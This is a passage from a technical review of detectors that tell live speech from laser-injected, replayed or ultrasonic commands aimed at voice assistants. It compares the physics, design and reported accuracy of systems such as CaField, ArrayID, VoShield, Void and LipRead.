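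Detectors that also cover replay make more errors. *Robust detection of machine induced audio attacks* describes a multi-channel system that detects several kinds of injection, including replay and inaudible commands. The system's equal error rate was 6.6% at best and 8.8% in new acoustic environments. EarArray's 99% was for an easier task that did not include replay.

### Comparing microphones to detect a laser

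A laser creates a larger loudness difference between microphones than any acoustic shadow does. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara and colleagues used light to control voice assistants from up to 110 metres away and through closed windows. A single beam puts the command into only one microphone's channel, so they proposed that manufacturers compare the channels and ignore any command that only one microphone received.

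Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that EarArray could detect laser injection without modification, though they tested no lasers in that paper. In the 2024 journal version, they report 100% accuracy against laser injection. This is plausible if one microphone receives speech and the others receive nothing, because the features then take their most extreme values.

*Protecting Voice-Activated Devices from Laser or Electromagnetic Attacks* (Yang, 2020) describes a similar check in more detail. It is a defensive publication, which discloses an idea so that nobody else can patent it. The device would learn from normal use how much the power of a command usually differs between its microphones. If a command fell outside that range, the device would ask for further proof before carrying it out. A false alarm would therefore be less annoying than if the device refused the command outright. The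 device could also, or instead, look for signs that its owner is nearby, such as Bluetooth or Wi-Fi activity. Yang reports no tests of either check.

Unlike Sugawara and colleagues, Yang reasons from differences between the microphones themselves. Manufacturers design a device's microphones to respond alike to sound but do not match their responses to light or electromagnetic waves. Yang therefore expects the recorded commands to differ in power by a factor of 100 (20 dB) or more, even if both microphones receive the same energy.

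Later measurements give this argument little support for light. Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals*, compared two samples of each of eight commercial microphones and found only small differences within each pair. Designers therefore can't rely on large differences in sensitivity to light when a device's microphones are all the same model. The argument may hold better for electromagnetic injection, where the wiring to each microphone can act as an antenna.

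*Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays* (Shi, He and Wang, 2024) reports successful injection on 29 devices, including products that combine the signals of several microphones. They do this to pick up speech better from different distances, so the result doesn't show how well a trained detector such as EarArray would have worked.

### How light becomes a signal

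To know what else a detector could look for, it helps to know why a microphone responds to light at all. Sugawara and colleagues could only offer hypotheses in 2020. Cyr and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, tested three mechanisms:

- The light warms the diaphragm, which bends because its materials expand by different amounts.
- The warm diaphragm heats the air behind it, and the expanding air pushes the diaphragm.
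- The light reaches the microphone's chip and frees electric charge there, which adds a voltage to the output without moving the diaphragm.

They separated these effects by varying the air pressure and the colour of the laser. First they used an infrared laser whose light carries too little energy to free charge in silicon, and lowered the air pressure to a tenth of normal, which left mainly the bending. They then let the air back in to see how much heated air contributed, and switched to other colours of light to add the electrical effect.

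Heated air was the main cause of the signal in seven of the eight microphones under blue light, which the diaphragm absorbs. Infrared light of a suitable wavelength passes through thin silicon and reaches the chip. In six of the eight microphones, the electrical signal it produced there was 2 to 100 times as strong as the signal from heating. The other two had diaphragms made mainly of aluminium nitride, which probably blocked the light.

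The heating effects give the recorded speech too much bass, whatever the voice in the original recording, because a diaphragm has less time to warm up and cool down when the light flickers faster. In the model of Cyr and colleagues, the bending signal falls as 1/*f*, where *f* is the frequency. The signal from heated air also falls as 1/*f* at low frequencies, but as 1/*f*^1.5 at high ones. From 200 Hz to 2 kHz, the amplitude therefore drops to between a tenth and a thirty-second of its starting value.

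Cyr and colleagues suggest that software could look for this excess of low frequencies or compare channels, perhaps using the way each microphone shifts the timing of different frequencies. Manufacturers could also build a small light or temperature sensor into the microphone to detect a strong beam directly. The experiments measured the injection but did not test any detector.

### Detecting a laser from one recording

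*Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* describes a detector that is based on the excess bass and needs only one channel. It splits the recording into frequency bands with a wavelet transform, which repeatedly divides the lowest band in two. It then calculates each band's variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur), and passes these to a support vector machine.

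The researchers asked 19 people to read five sentences in front of a Google smart speaker, then injected recordings of the same sentences by laser. The genuine class therefore consisted of live speech, unlike EarArray's. The set is small, with 95 recordings of each kind:

| What the detector had not met in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The particular recordings | 98% |
| The speakers | 100% |
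| The speakers and the sentences | 100% |

The last test used 20 recordings, from five speakers and two sentences. A detector with a true error rate of nearly 14% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 20 right.

A standard set of spectral features, developed for other speech tasks and common in replay detection, did equally well in all three tests. This suggests that laser recordings from this set-up are easy to recognise and that the wavelet method adds little. The system did worse when it had to judge each second separately, as it would need to if only part of a command came from a laser. It classified 80% of the seconds correctly, or 76% when some seconds were half laser and half ordinary sound.

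All the laser recordings came from one set-up with a cheap laser. Cyr and colleagues found that the injected signal depends on the light's colour and the microphone's design, so the accuracy could be quite different on other equipment.

### Blocking the light

A shield blocks light before it reaches the microphone's diaphragm, so the device doesn't need to detect the attack. Sugawara and colleagues point to existing microphone designs that place a silicon plate or a movable shutter in front of the diaphragm, mainly to protect it from sudden pressure. Sound can travel around such a barrier, but a straight beam of light cannot. A simpler option is an opaque cover over the hole in the device's casing. The researchers thought the thick fabric of Apple's HomePod might already be enough, but they had injected commands through the thinner fabric of the Google Home Mini.

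Any light-blocking material has to stop infrared and ultraviolet as well as visible light. In their 2025 measurements, Cyr and colleagues found that infrared still reached sensitive parts, although seven of the eight microphones had a drop of opaque resin over the chip. They recommend better coverage and more suitable resin. Switching to another type of microphone is not a solution by itself, since Sugawara and colleagues also injected a signal into a larger, conventional one.

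Cyr and colleagues warn that a shield against light often blocks sound too, which makes the microphone less sensitive. They consider heated air the hardest of the three effects to suppress, because a microphone's diaphragm has to touch the air to work. A larger air space behind the diaphragm would weaken the false signal but also change how the microphone responds to speech.

The barrier can also be placed farther from the microphone. *Evaluation and defense of light commands attacks against voice controllable systems* (2021) reproduced the injection through a car window and tested countermeasures such as sunscreen film on the glass. The film requires no change to the microphone, but it protects only against light that comes through that window.

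Yang also objects that redesigning devices with a shield would not protect the millions already in use, whereas a software update could add a comparison between microphones to those devices. Yang's other objection is that electromagnetic waves pass through a light shield.

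## Sound-field fingerprints that separate a mouth from a loudspeaker

Replayed commands can get past Speaker-Sonar, 2MA and EarArray. Detecting them requires a difference between a mouth and a loudspeaker that remains when both produce the same words in the same voice. The sound field differs because a mouth in a head spreads sound in a different pattern from a cone in a box.

### How a mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound

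Every real sound source is larger than a point, so sound leaves several parts of it at once. Straight ahead, sound waves from these parts travel nearly equal distances and reinforce each other. Off to one side, sound from the far edge arrives later than sound from the near edge, and the two partly cancel. This makes the source louder in some directions than in others, a property called directivity.

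Directivity depends on the size of the source compared with the wavelength. Yang, Cui and Zheng (2023), in *VoShield*, use the standard formula for a flat, round diaphragm. It gives the sound pressure at an angle θ from straight ahead, as a fraction of the pressure in front:

*D*(θ) = |2*J*₁(*ka* sin θ) / (*ka* sin θ)|

Here *a* is the radius of the diaphragm, *k* is 2π times the frequency divided by the speed of sound, and *J*₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates with shrinking amplitude. At 2 kHz, a loudspeaker cone 16 cm across sends a quarter as much pressure to the side as to the front, while an opening 5 cm across sends 90% as much. At 200 Hz, both send almost the same amount in every direction.

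A mouth differs from a flat diaphragm, and the head and torso also affect where the voice goes. In *The Catcher in the Field*, Yan, Long and colleagues (2019) cite measurements showing that adults can open their mouths about 5 cm on average and 7.5 cm at most. They expect the mouth to affect directivity mainly above 2.3 kHz, the frequency at which half a wavelength equals the widest opening. For an average opening, that frequency would be 3.4 kHz. The head, about 17 cm wide, blocks sound travelling backwards and reflects some of it forwards, mostly above 1 kHz, where half a wavelength is shorter than the head's width. The torso has a similar effect at lower frequencies.

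A loudspeaker's sound comes mainly from its diaphragm and partly from its vibrating case. These parts keep the same size and shape throughout a command, whereas a mouth opens and closes with every syllable.

Loudspeakers also differ greatly. The four that Yang and colleagues tested ranged from a phone's built-in speaker, 12 by 16 mm, to a soundbar 335 mm wide. They share no single sound-field pattern that a detector could look for.

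### CaField and the phone's two microphones

CaField, the detector that Yan and colleagues published in 2019, learns the sound field of one particular user. It samples the field with the microphones at the top and bottom of a phone and calculates, for each frequency,

fieldprint = log(*y*₁ / *y*₂)

where *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the strengths of the sound in the two channels. If one microphone receives twice as much pressure as the other at 1 kHz, the value there is log 2, or 0.3. If the user then speaks twice as loudly, both strengths double and the value stays the same.

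The ratio removes the words as well as the volume. Meng, Li and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving Liveness Detection for Securing Smart Voice Interfaces*, write out what is left. In the notation of the first section, with separate factors for the paths to each microphone, it is

log(*y*₁ / *y*₂) = log(*M*₁ / *M*₂) + log(*A*₁ / *A*₂)

The command itself, *x*, cancels out. The first term describes how differently the mouth sends sound towards the two microphones, and for a loudspeaker *L*₁ and *L*₂ replace it. Using an expensive loudspeaker with a perfectly natural tone doesn't help an attacker here, because any change that is the same in every direction also cancels out.

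The mouth's directivity changes from one speech sound to the next. When Yan and colleagues measured 44 English speech sounds, the fieldprints differed, especially above 500 Hz. CaField therefore cuts the recording into 20-millisecond frames and averages their fieldprints. In the researchers' tests, the average settled after about one second of speech and varied little from sentence to sentence. CaField reduces this average to nine numbers, covering frequencies up to 4 kHz, and compares them with a statistical model of the user's earlier recordings. By the half-wavelength rule, this range contains more information about the head, the torso and the phone's position than about the opening of an average mouth.

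The researchers asked 20 people to speak 100 commands each, half with the phone beside the head, as in a call, and half with it in front of them. For each position, they used ten commands to train the model and 40 to test it. They then replayed all the commands through eight devices, including a television, a laptop and a smart speaker, producing 16,000 injected commands. CaField was 99.16% accurate, with a false acceptance rate of 0.82%, a false rejection rate of 0.97% and an equal error rate of 0.85%. It did better with the phone beside the head (0.38%) than in front (1.28%). When the designers tried to evade their own detector, at most 3% of the replayed commands passed.

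Because the model describes one person, it also rejects other people. The equal error rate was 1.84% for telling participants apart and 2% for a pair of identical twins imitating each other.

### Why the phone has to stay in place

The second term in the formula, log(*A*₁ / *A*₂), depends on where the phone is. If its microphones are 10 and 18 cm from the mouth, distance alone makes the nearer channel 5.1 dB louder. Moving the phone 4 cm farther away reduces the difference to 3.9 dB, although nothing about the mouth has changed. At 2 metres, distance would produce a difference of only about 0.6 dB, even with the phone pointing straight at the user.

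Yan and colleagues found that CaField tolerates movements of a few centimetres, but they advise users to avoid movements of more than 4 cm. One participant enrolled and then used the system for 12 days, trying to hold the phone in the same place each time. The false rejection rate was 0% on most days, but with the phone beside the head it reached 3%, 10% and 13% on three days. The rate also varied with location. After two participants enrolled in a meeting room, CaField rejected none of their commands in an office, 2.5% in a hallway, 5% outdoors and 18% in a toilet stall.

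Phone position may also have made the main test easier. The researchers recorded the loudspeakers from positions similar to those the participants had used, but a phone can't be placed beside a loudspeaker exactly as it is beside an ear. Some of the difference between genuine and replayed fieldprints could therefore have come from differences in distance rather than from how the sources radiate sound.

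Two later groups tested CaField outside the conditions it was built for. Yang and colleagues ran it on recordings made half a metre from a microphone array, where it was 83.9% accurate and blocked 28% of genuine commands. Meng and colleagues measured 77.99% accuracy on the ArrayID recordings, made at up to 2.4 metres, where blocking every command would have scored 69%. These results confirm a limit already stated by CaField's designers, who had restricted it to devices within arm's reach and left longer distances to future work.

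### ArrayID and the ring of microphones

ArrayID, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022, is meant for someone speaking across a room. It works in six steps:

1. It turns each channel into a spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and keeps frequencies up to 5 kHz.
2. It divides every spectrogram into a grid of 100 frequency bands and 20 time slots and adds up the strength in each cell.
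3. For each cell, it calculates the standard deviation across the channels.
4. It averages these values over time, smooths and rescales them, and reduces them to 40 numbers, which Meng and colleagues call the array fingerprint.
5. It adds two more sets of features. One describes how the energy below 1 kHz is distributed. The other summarises the shape of the spectrum at the nearest microphone and at the one opposite, using linear prediction cepstral coefficients, a standard compact description of speech.
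6. A small neural network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, uses all three sets to classify the command as live or replayed.

On a desktop computer this took 0.12 seconds for six channels and 0.38 seconds for eight.

The standard deviation is there to remove the effect of direction. Take a ring with a radius of 5 cm and a distant source. Each microphone is slightly nearer to the source than the centre of the ring, or slightly farther from it. The spread of the path lengths is the standard deviation of those differences:

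| Direction of the source | Two microphones, path differences | Spread | Six microphones, path differences | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In line with the first microphone | −5, +5 cm | 7.07 cm | −5, −2.5, +2.5, +5, +2.5, −2.5 cm | 3.87 cm |
| 30° round | −4.33, +4.33 cm | 6.12 cm | −4.33, 0, +4.33, +4.33, 0, −4.33 cm | 3.87 cm |
| 90° round | 0, 0 cm | 0 cm | 0, +4.33, +4.33, 0, −4.33, −4.33 cm | 3.87 cm |

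With two microphones 10 cm apart, the spread runs from 0 to 7.07 cm as the source moves round. With six, whatever one microphone loses, the others make up. Meng and colleagues simulated sources 1 to 3 metres away and found that the spread for six microphones varied by less than a thousandth of a centimetre. (They print an average of 3.38 cm, but the formula behind their 7.07 cm gives 3.87 cm.)

### Does the explanation hold?

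The geometry is sound, but the paper's account of what the fingerprint measures is not. Meng and colleagues treat the source as a point and assume that the air absorbs sound along each path. For microphone *i* at distance *d*ᵢ, the received sound is

*y*ᵢ = *C* · e^(−α*d*ᵢ) · *s*

where *s* is the sound leaving the source, *C* is a constant and α is the absorption coefficient. Taking the logarithm of each channel and then the standard deviation removes both *C* and *s*. What is left is α times the spread of the path lengths, multiplied by a constant.

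That result does not distinguish a mouth from a loudspeaker. The paper's notation suggests that α depends on the sound *s*, but air absorbs a given frequency equally whatever produced it. If the model were complete, the two sources would have the same array fingerprint.

The effect would also be too small to use. Even at 20 kHz, air absorbs only about 0.05 dB over 10 cm, and it absorbs less below 5 kHz, the range ArrayID uses. Ordinary differences in sensitivity between microphones are much larger than that.

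Directivity is a better explanation, and the ArrayID paper turns to it later, when explaining how the system detects replay with an altered spectrum. It says that neither human vocal organs nor playback devices can be regarded as points, and a footnote adds that they were treated as points only to simplify the analysis. The follow-up system, LiveArray, drops the absorption model and gives the source a separate factor for each microphone, as in the formula for CaField above. The evidence that the fingerprint stays stable therefore comes from measurement. One participant spoke from 0.6 metres with the array turned to three different angles, and again from 1.2 metres. The ratio between two microphones changed drastically, while the fingerprint from the whole ring stayed similar.

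ArrayID's definition of the array fingerprint uses logarithms, but the third step of its published procedure takes the standard deviation of the raw strengths. The fingerprint therefore also contains some of the ordinary spectrum of the voice, which any single microphone could have measured. Suppose one channel is 10% stronger than another at every frequency, and the voice is ten times as strong at 500 Hz as at 3 kHz. The logarithms differ by the same amount at both frequencies, but the raw strengths differ by ten times as much at 500 Hz.

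The two extra sets of features rely on the ordinary spectrum even more directly. Meng and colleagues illustrate the array fingerprint alone with a few commands, but their accuracy figures are for all three sets together, so it is unclear how much of ArrayID's success comes from the sound field. Void, a detector that needs only one channel, was 98.81% accurate on the same recordings, so most of them could be classified correctly without an array.

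### How ArrayID performed

The main set contains 32,780 recordings of 20 people and 14 playback devices, including phones, tablets, a laptop and several loudspeakers. Participants spoke 20 commands from up to four distances. The researchers then put the playback device where the person had been, so the classifier could not tell the two apart by position alone. The 99.84% accuracy given earlier comes from this set.

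Most changes in the conditions made little difference:

| What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on 10% of the recordings instead of half | 99.14% |
| Distance not used in training | 99.41% to 99.66% |
| Person facing towards the array, sideways or away | 99.31% to 100% |
| Person walking while speaking | 98.2% |
| Another room | 99.3% |
| Four, six or eight microphones | 99.78%, 99.82% and 99.90% |
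| One participant, 24 and 48 hours later | over 98% |

Training on 10% of the recordings required about 51 genuine commands per person, or less than three minutes of speech. The tests of a different room and of facing direction used only one phone model to replay the commands. The classifier's training data probably included the participants in these tests, because it did much worse with new people.

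To see how the classifier handles strangers, Meng and colleagues trained it on 19 people and tested it on the twentieth, repeating this for each person. Average accuracy fell to 92.97%. It stayed above 95% for 11 of the 20 people, but for one it fell from 99.87% to 74.53%. The paper doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections in this test. If 7% of genuine commands failed, a guest who spoke 20 commands in a day would have to repeat one or two of them.

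A new user can help train the classifier by recording only genuine commands. Meng and colleagues tried this with 18 users, training the classifier on each user's genuine commands and on replayed commands from the other 17. It caught 99.68% of the injected commands overall. The test included only injected commands, so it did not measure how often the system would block the new user.

Noise is a larger problem. Meng and colleagues trained the classifier in a room at 30 dB and then played white noise. Accuracy fell from 98.8% at 45 dB to 86.3% at 65 dB, which is a little louder than ordinary conversation. They consider the detector reliable only below 50 dB, and they assume a quiet room during enrolment. A kitchen with the extractor fan running would probably exceed 50 dB.

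With only 10% of the recordings used for training, ArrayID accepted 0.58% of injected commands overall, but 3.15% and 4.14% of those from two portable loudspeakers. The researchers had used those two devices with only one participant, who also had the highest error rate in the main test, so these data aren't enough to tell whether the devices or the participant caused the higher rates.

ArrayID caught 100% of replayed commands from an Amazon Echo, 97.29% from a phone and 92.74% from an iPad when their spectrum had been altered to resemble live speech. It also caught all 200 commands from two other attacks, one that disguises the words and one that imitates a particular speaker. These results support comparing channels, because correcting the spectrum at one microphone doesn't reproduce the differences between several microphones.

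Meng and colleagues also tested ArrayID on ReMASC, a public set of genuine and replayed speech made by another group and released in 2019. ReMASC was recorded with four microphone arrays indoors, outdoors and in vehicles. On the 12,023 recordings from circular arrays, ArrayID was 97.78% accurate, compared with 84.37% for Void and 82.44% for CaField. ArrayID led Void by 13 percentage points here, compared with one on the researchers' own recordings. The larger lead is better evidence for using an array, although ArrayID's other features and different classifier may also contribute to it.

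LiveArray uses the same three types of features but trains its classifier with federated learning, in which each smart speaker trains on its own users' voices and shares only the classifier's parameters with a central server. Recordings stay in the home, and a speaker with few users still benefits from training on other speakers' data. LiveArray was 99.16% accurate, slightly below ArrayID.

### Adding phase to loudness

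ArrayID compares the strength of each frequency but discards its phase (its position within the wave cycle), which contains the arrival times. The detector in *Robust detection of machine induced audio attacks* (2021) feeds both the magnitude and phase spectrograms of all the channels to a neural network. The network learns the useful differences from this data, without a formula for a mouth or a loudspeaker.

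Its designers also expected a change of room to cause errors, so they used unsupervised domain adaptation, which adjusts a network to a new setting using recordings made there that nobody has labelled as genuine or injected. The detector's error rates, given earlier, look worse than ArrayID's, but its tests covered a wider range of attacks and used the public replay set as well as the researchers' own recordings.

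### VoShield and the moving mouth

VoShield, the 2023 detector by Yang and colleagues, checks how much the ratio between two channels changes during a command. The ratio should fluctuate as a mouth opens and closes, and stay steadier for a loudspeaker, whose size is fixed. In principle, the detector therefore doesn't need the user's position, as long as the user stays in roughly the same place during the command.

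The system takes the first second of speech from a square array of four microphones and makes a spectrogram for each channel, using overlapping windows of 50 milliseconds. For each of four microphone pairs, it subtracts one microphone's logarithmic spectrogram from the other's. The pairs lie along different directions because a pair in line with the source, or at right angles to that line, reveals little about the size of the source's opening. In the resulting images, a loudspeaker tends to produce steady horizontal stripes, while a person produces a more random pattern. A neural network learns to distinguish the two and gives more weight to the most informative pairs.

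Yang and colleagues collected about 13,000 recordings in a meeting room, from 12 volunteers and four playback devices. They trained and tuned the network on a random 85% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 98.2%, with a false acceptance rate of 2.1%, a false rejection rate of 1.6% and an equal error rate of 2.0%. Each volunteer said each command three times per session, so the training set probably contained near-copies of many test recordings.

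| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m from the array | 98.9% |
| 3 m | 92.9% |
| 4 m | 89.1% |
| Facing the array, at 1 m | 99.1% |
| Facing away, at 1 m | 91.5% |
| Network trained for each user separately | 98.9% |
| User not in the training data | 86.2% |
| The same, after adding 2 minutes of the user's speech | 90.1% |

The decline with distance fits the theory. From farther away, the microphones of a small array lie in almost the same direction from the mouth, so they receive almost the same part of its sound field. But the diaphragm formula predicts a very small effect even at close range. When a mouth 1 metre away and turned 30° from the array opens from 2.5 to 5 cm across, the ratio between two microphones 10 cm apart changes by less than 0.1 dB at 2 kHz and by about 1.2 dB at 8 kHz. Most of the useful evidence from the mouth opening itself should therefore be at high frequencies,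 where speech is weaker. Head movements, echoes and background noise also change the ratio, and the network may have learned from those too.

Yang and colleagues object that ArrayID needs many microphones in a circular layout, and that an attacker can manipulate the features it takes from the ordinary spectrum. ArrayID reached 99.78% accuracy with four microphones, which weakens the objection about their number, but those four were also evenly spaced on a circle. The objection about spectral features is harder to dismiss because nobody has published ArrayID's accuracy without them.

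VoShield avoids single-channel features, but its accuracy still depends on the user. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for people who were not in its training data, compared with 7 for ArrayID on different data. Yang and colleagues suggest that pauses, rhythm and the shape of the mouth still affect the pattern. When they retrained the network to recognise which of the 12 volunteers was speaking, it identified the right person 87.6% of the time.

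## Spectral fingerprints that need only one microphone

A detector that needs only one channel can run on a phone, a voice recorder or a bare microphone sensor. A microphone array costs more, so it has to perform better to be worth using. ArrayID, which uses an array, clearly outperformed the single-channel detector Void on the ReMASC dataset, but only narrowly on recordings made by ArrayID's own designers.

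A single microphone provides no delays or loudness ratios to compare, so the detector has to recognise the loudspeaker's factor *L* in a spectrum that also depends on the words and the room. Some designers look at frequencies where a live voice has almost no energy, while others train a classifier on the overall shape of the spectrum.

### Energy below the voice

Blue, Vargas and Traynor look for sound too low for a human voice in *Hello, Is It Me You're Looking For?* (2018). Men's vocal cords typically vibrate at 85 to 180 Hz and women's at 165 to 255 Hz. The rest of the vocal tract strengthens or weakens the resulting frequencies but adds no lower ones. A live voice therefore has very little energy in the sub-bass range (20 to 80 Hz), while loudspeakers produce more.

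The three researchers also patented the test, and the University of Florida Research Foundation's *Method and apparatus for differentiating between human and electronic speaker* sets out the steps. The software cuts a command into pieces of 0.1 seconds and calculates for each

energy balance = *E*(sub-bass) / *E*(20–250 Hz)

where *E* is the energy in that range. It then discards outlying pieces and takes the median of the rest, so that one knock on a table doesn't decide the result. Suppose a person's voice has 1 unit of energy in the sub-bass and 9 units above it, a balance of 0.10. A small loudspeaker might add 1 unit of sub-bass and lose half the energy above it, which gives 2 / 6.5, or 0.31. The researchers' threshold for noisy rooms was 0.2345.

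The inventors attribute the extra sub-bass to the loudspeaker's case, whose resonant frequency they link to the distance between its walls. That link doesn't work for household loudspeakers, because air between walls 30 cm apart resonates at about 570 Hz, and a resonance at 80 Hz would need walls more than 2 metres apart. Some bass loudspeakers resonate in the sub-bass because they have a port, an opening that strengthens low notes. For small loudspeakers, a simpler explanation is their weak output between 80 and 250 Hz, which raises the balance even without extra sub-bass. The inventors also mention this effect, and they found small loudspeakers the easiest to detect.

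For the tests, eight people spoke eight phrases, and the researchers replayed them through eight loudspeakers, including a laptop, two televisions and a soundbar:

| Room | Genuine commands blocked | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet bedroom | 1 of 58 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Office with white noise and conversations | 3 of 60 | 5.0% | 4.3% |

One error in 58 comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be as high as 8%. The inventors blame the errors in the noisy office on their noise filter, which removed the weaker bass from women's voices and so raised the voices' energy balance. If they are right, the detector would block women more often than men in a noisy home, unless the women spoke louder.

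The researchers recorded with a four-microphone array designed to pick up speech from across a room and used only one of its channels. The patent gives no distance between the speaker and the array, so the working range of the test is unknown.

### Void and the shape of the whole spectrum

Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *Void*, use a much wider part of the spectrum, up to 15 kHz. Void adds up the power at each frequency over the whole command and reduces the result, together with the original recording, to 97 numbers of four kinds:

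- **Power at low frequencies.** These 48 values describe the spectrum up to about 5 kHz.
- **Spread of power.** In one example, 70% of a live voice's power was below 1 kHz. For a phone's loudspeaker, the same share extended to about 4 kHz.
- **Peaks.** Better loudspeakers spread power much as a voice does, but their output has fewer sharp peaks at low frequencies.
- **Linear prediction cepstral coefficients.** These 12 values summarise the spectrum more generally, as they do in ArrayID.

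A support vector machine then classifies the command as live or replayed.

Void's designers kept it small to meet requirements they had gathered from speech engineers at a large company. The engineers wanted an equal error rate of around 10% or less and typically ruled out anything that added 100 milliseconds or more of delay. On a server, Void took 35 milliseconds per command and used 2 MB of memory. A neural network from the winning entry in ASVspoof 2017, a public competition in replay detection, took 270 milliseconds and used 304 MB.

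Ahmed and colleagues collected 10,209 genuine commands from 120 people and 244,964 replayed ones, using 15 playback devices and 12 recording devices. Void's equal error rate was 0.3% on this set and 11.6% on the competition's recordings, which were made with 26 playback and 25 recording devices. At the higher rate, Void would block about two commands a day in a household that speaks 20. Combining Void with features that speech recognisers already calculate reduced the rate to 8.7%, which is within the engineers' limit.

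The competition was the harder test. The researchers split their own recordings at random, so the same people and loudspeakers probably appeared in both the training and test data. They also recorded all the genuine commands on two phone models but the replays on a wider range of devices, so the classifier may have learned some differences between microphones. The competition tested detectors on people who were not in the training data, and its playback devices included professional studio equipment. Void caught only 81% of the commands replayed through one studio loudspeaker.

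Even on the researchers' own recordings, the 0.3% equal error rate may be too optimistic for a working device. Ahmed and colleagues also report a recall of 85.2% on this set, without stating which class it refers to. Recall is the share of a class that the detector identifies correctly, so at the threshold used for that figure, Void misclassified about 15% of either the genuine or the injected commands. A low equal error rate shows that a good threshold exists for these recordings, but a manufacturer would still have to find it before selling the device.

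In another test, the researchers trained Void on 20 men and a single loudspeaker, then changed the people and the equipment:

| Test recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Other men, same loudspeaker | 0.04% |
| Women, same loudspeaker | 1.9% |
| Other men, three new loudspeakers | 3.1% |
| Women, two new loudspeakers | 4.8% |

New loudspeakers increased the errors more than new voices did. This is a problem because a detector's designers can't know which loudspeaker an attacker will use. Training on more loudspeakers probably helps. With a classifier trained on a wider set, Void caught 96.2% of nearly 120,000 replays recorded around an office building, but this test included no new genuine commands.

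Distance had little effect on Void's accuracy. With the loudspeaker 15, 130 and 260 cm from the microphone, the equal error rates were 0.72%, 0.85% and 0.15%. CaField and VoShield, which compare signals from different microphones, became less accurate over similar distances. However, the researchers moved only the loudspeaker in Void's test and used the same genuine commands for all three distances, so the results don't show how well Void recognises a person across a room.

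When the designers tried to evade their own detector, it still caught 86% to 89% of the commands. It also caught all 311 commands injected by ultrasound. Those 311 came from one synthetic voice and one ultrasonic loudspeaker, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against other equipment.

### Breath on the microphone

When someone says "p" close to a microphone, a puff of breath hits it and produces a short, low-frequency burst called pop noise. This burst is useful evidence that a live person is speaking, because a loudspeaker's diaphragm pushes air back and forth without blowing a stream of it towards the microphone. Shiota, Villavicencio and colleagues (2015), in *Voice liveness detection algorithms based on pop noise caused by human breath*, showed that pop noise could distinguish live speech from synthetic speech.

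*VoicePop* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to phones. It divides a spoken passphrase into individual speech sounds and checks which of them coincide with a pop. This is stricter than looking for any burst of low-frequency noise, because a gust of wind is unlikely to coincide with the right sounds.

Breath spreads out and slows down within a short distance, so VoicePop needs the phone close to the mouth. That suits someone unlocking a phone by voice. A smart speaker across the room would pick up the owner's words but not their breath, so this kind of detector would reject the owner's voice as well as a loudspeaker's.

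### What ultrasound leaves below 50 Hz

Ultrasound injection also leaves evidence below the voice, but the microphone itself produces it. When speech *v* arrives on an ultrasonic carrier, the squared term in the microphone's response leaves a recording proportional to

1 + 2*v* + *v*²

The 1 is a constant offset, and the middle term is the command. The last term, *v*², is a by-product that ordinary speech would not normally contain. *Inaudible Voice Commands: The Long-Range Attack and Defense* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes LipRead, a detector built to find it.

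The squaring also produces the differences between the voice's own frequencies. The pitch of a voice wavers, so its lowest note occupies a band about 20 Hz wide, and so does each of its harmonics (the higher notes at multiples of that frequency). In a band from 140 to 160 Hz, for example, the differences run from 0 to 20 Hz. The harmonic from 290 to 310 Hz and all the others produce the same differences, so the by-products add up below 20 Hz, where a live voice has almost no energy.

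LipRead measures three things:

1. **Power below 50 Hz.** The *v*² term raises it, especially when the command is loud.
2. **Correlation over time.** The energy below about 20 Hz should rise and fall with the energy of the voice's lowest note.
3. **Skew of the waveform.** A square is never negative, so *v*² pushes the peaks of the recording in the positive direction.

Roy and colleagues first tried using only the power below 50 Hz, but fans, air conditioners and wind caused false alarms. Checking whether that power correlates with the speech helps because a fan doesn't get louder and softer in time with someone's words. The same household noises fall in the sub-bass range used to detect replay, and that test has no comparable check.

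The researchers recorded five hours of live commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones, using Samsung S6 phones and separate microphone chips of a kind common in consumer devices. They report that, overall, 97% of LipRead's alarms were correct (its precision) and that it detected 98% of injected commands (its recall), which makes the false acceptance rate 2%. If both sets contained about the same number of commands per hour, this precision implies that LipRead blocked about 4% of genuine commands, or six a week in a household that speaks 20 a day. Very loud background noise caused more false alarms but few missed attacks.

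LipRead needs no training for a particular user or device. Roy and colleagues set the boundary between live and injected commands once, using all three measurements. They tried to evade the detector themselves, with little effect, but could not prove that every attempt would fail.

Before settling on this design, they tried comparing a command's loudness across several microphones, the idea EarArray later used. This distinguished speech from ultrasound well, but they abandoned it because they found a way to evade it and because it needs an array, which many phones, wearables and household appliances lack. Good accuracy in ordinary tests was therefore not enough to justify the cost of an array.

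### The trace depends on the microphone

The *v*² term comes from the microphone, so it differs between microphones. One model may distort ultrasound more than another, and filtering out low frequencies to reduce wind noise would also remove much of the evidence that LipRead relies on. A boundary drawn from one phone model and a few chips may therefore be wrong for other devices. Zhang and colleagues based EarArray on how sound travels around a device, partly to avoid this dependence.

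The carrier line used by MicGuard, the 2024 detector from Liu and colleagues, doesn't appear in recordings from every device. A converter that takes 48,000 samples a second can't represent a 32 kHz tone correctly. If any of the tone gets through the low-pass filter, it appears in the recording at 48 − 32 = 16 kHz. In their published examples, this line was present in ultrasound recordings from an iPhone XR and two voice recorders, but absent from one made on an iPhone 6s. Liu and colleagues explain that filters weaken high frequencies gradually, so whether the carrier survives depends on the filter and the strength of the attack.

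The sub-bass test for replay has a similar weakness. It requires a microphone that records 20 to 80 Hz accurately and has a known frequency response, so that software can correct for that response. Its inventors had the manufacturer's response curve for their array, but an app running on many different phones may not have a curve for each.

### Learning only what normal audio looks like

Two later detectors avoid this problem by learning what ordinary recordings have in common and flagging recordings that differ. In principle, they need no examples of attacks and no data from the device they protect.

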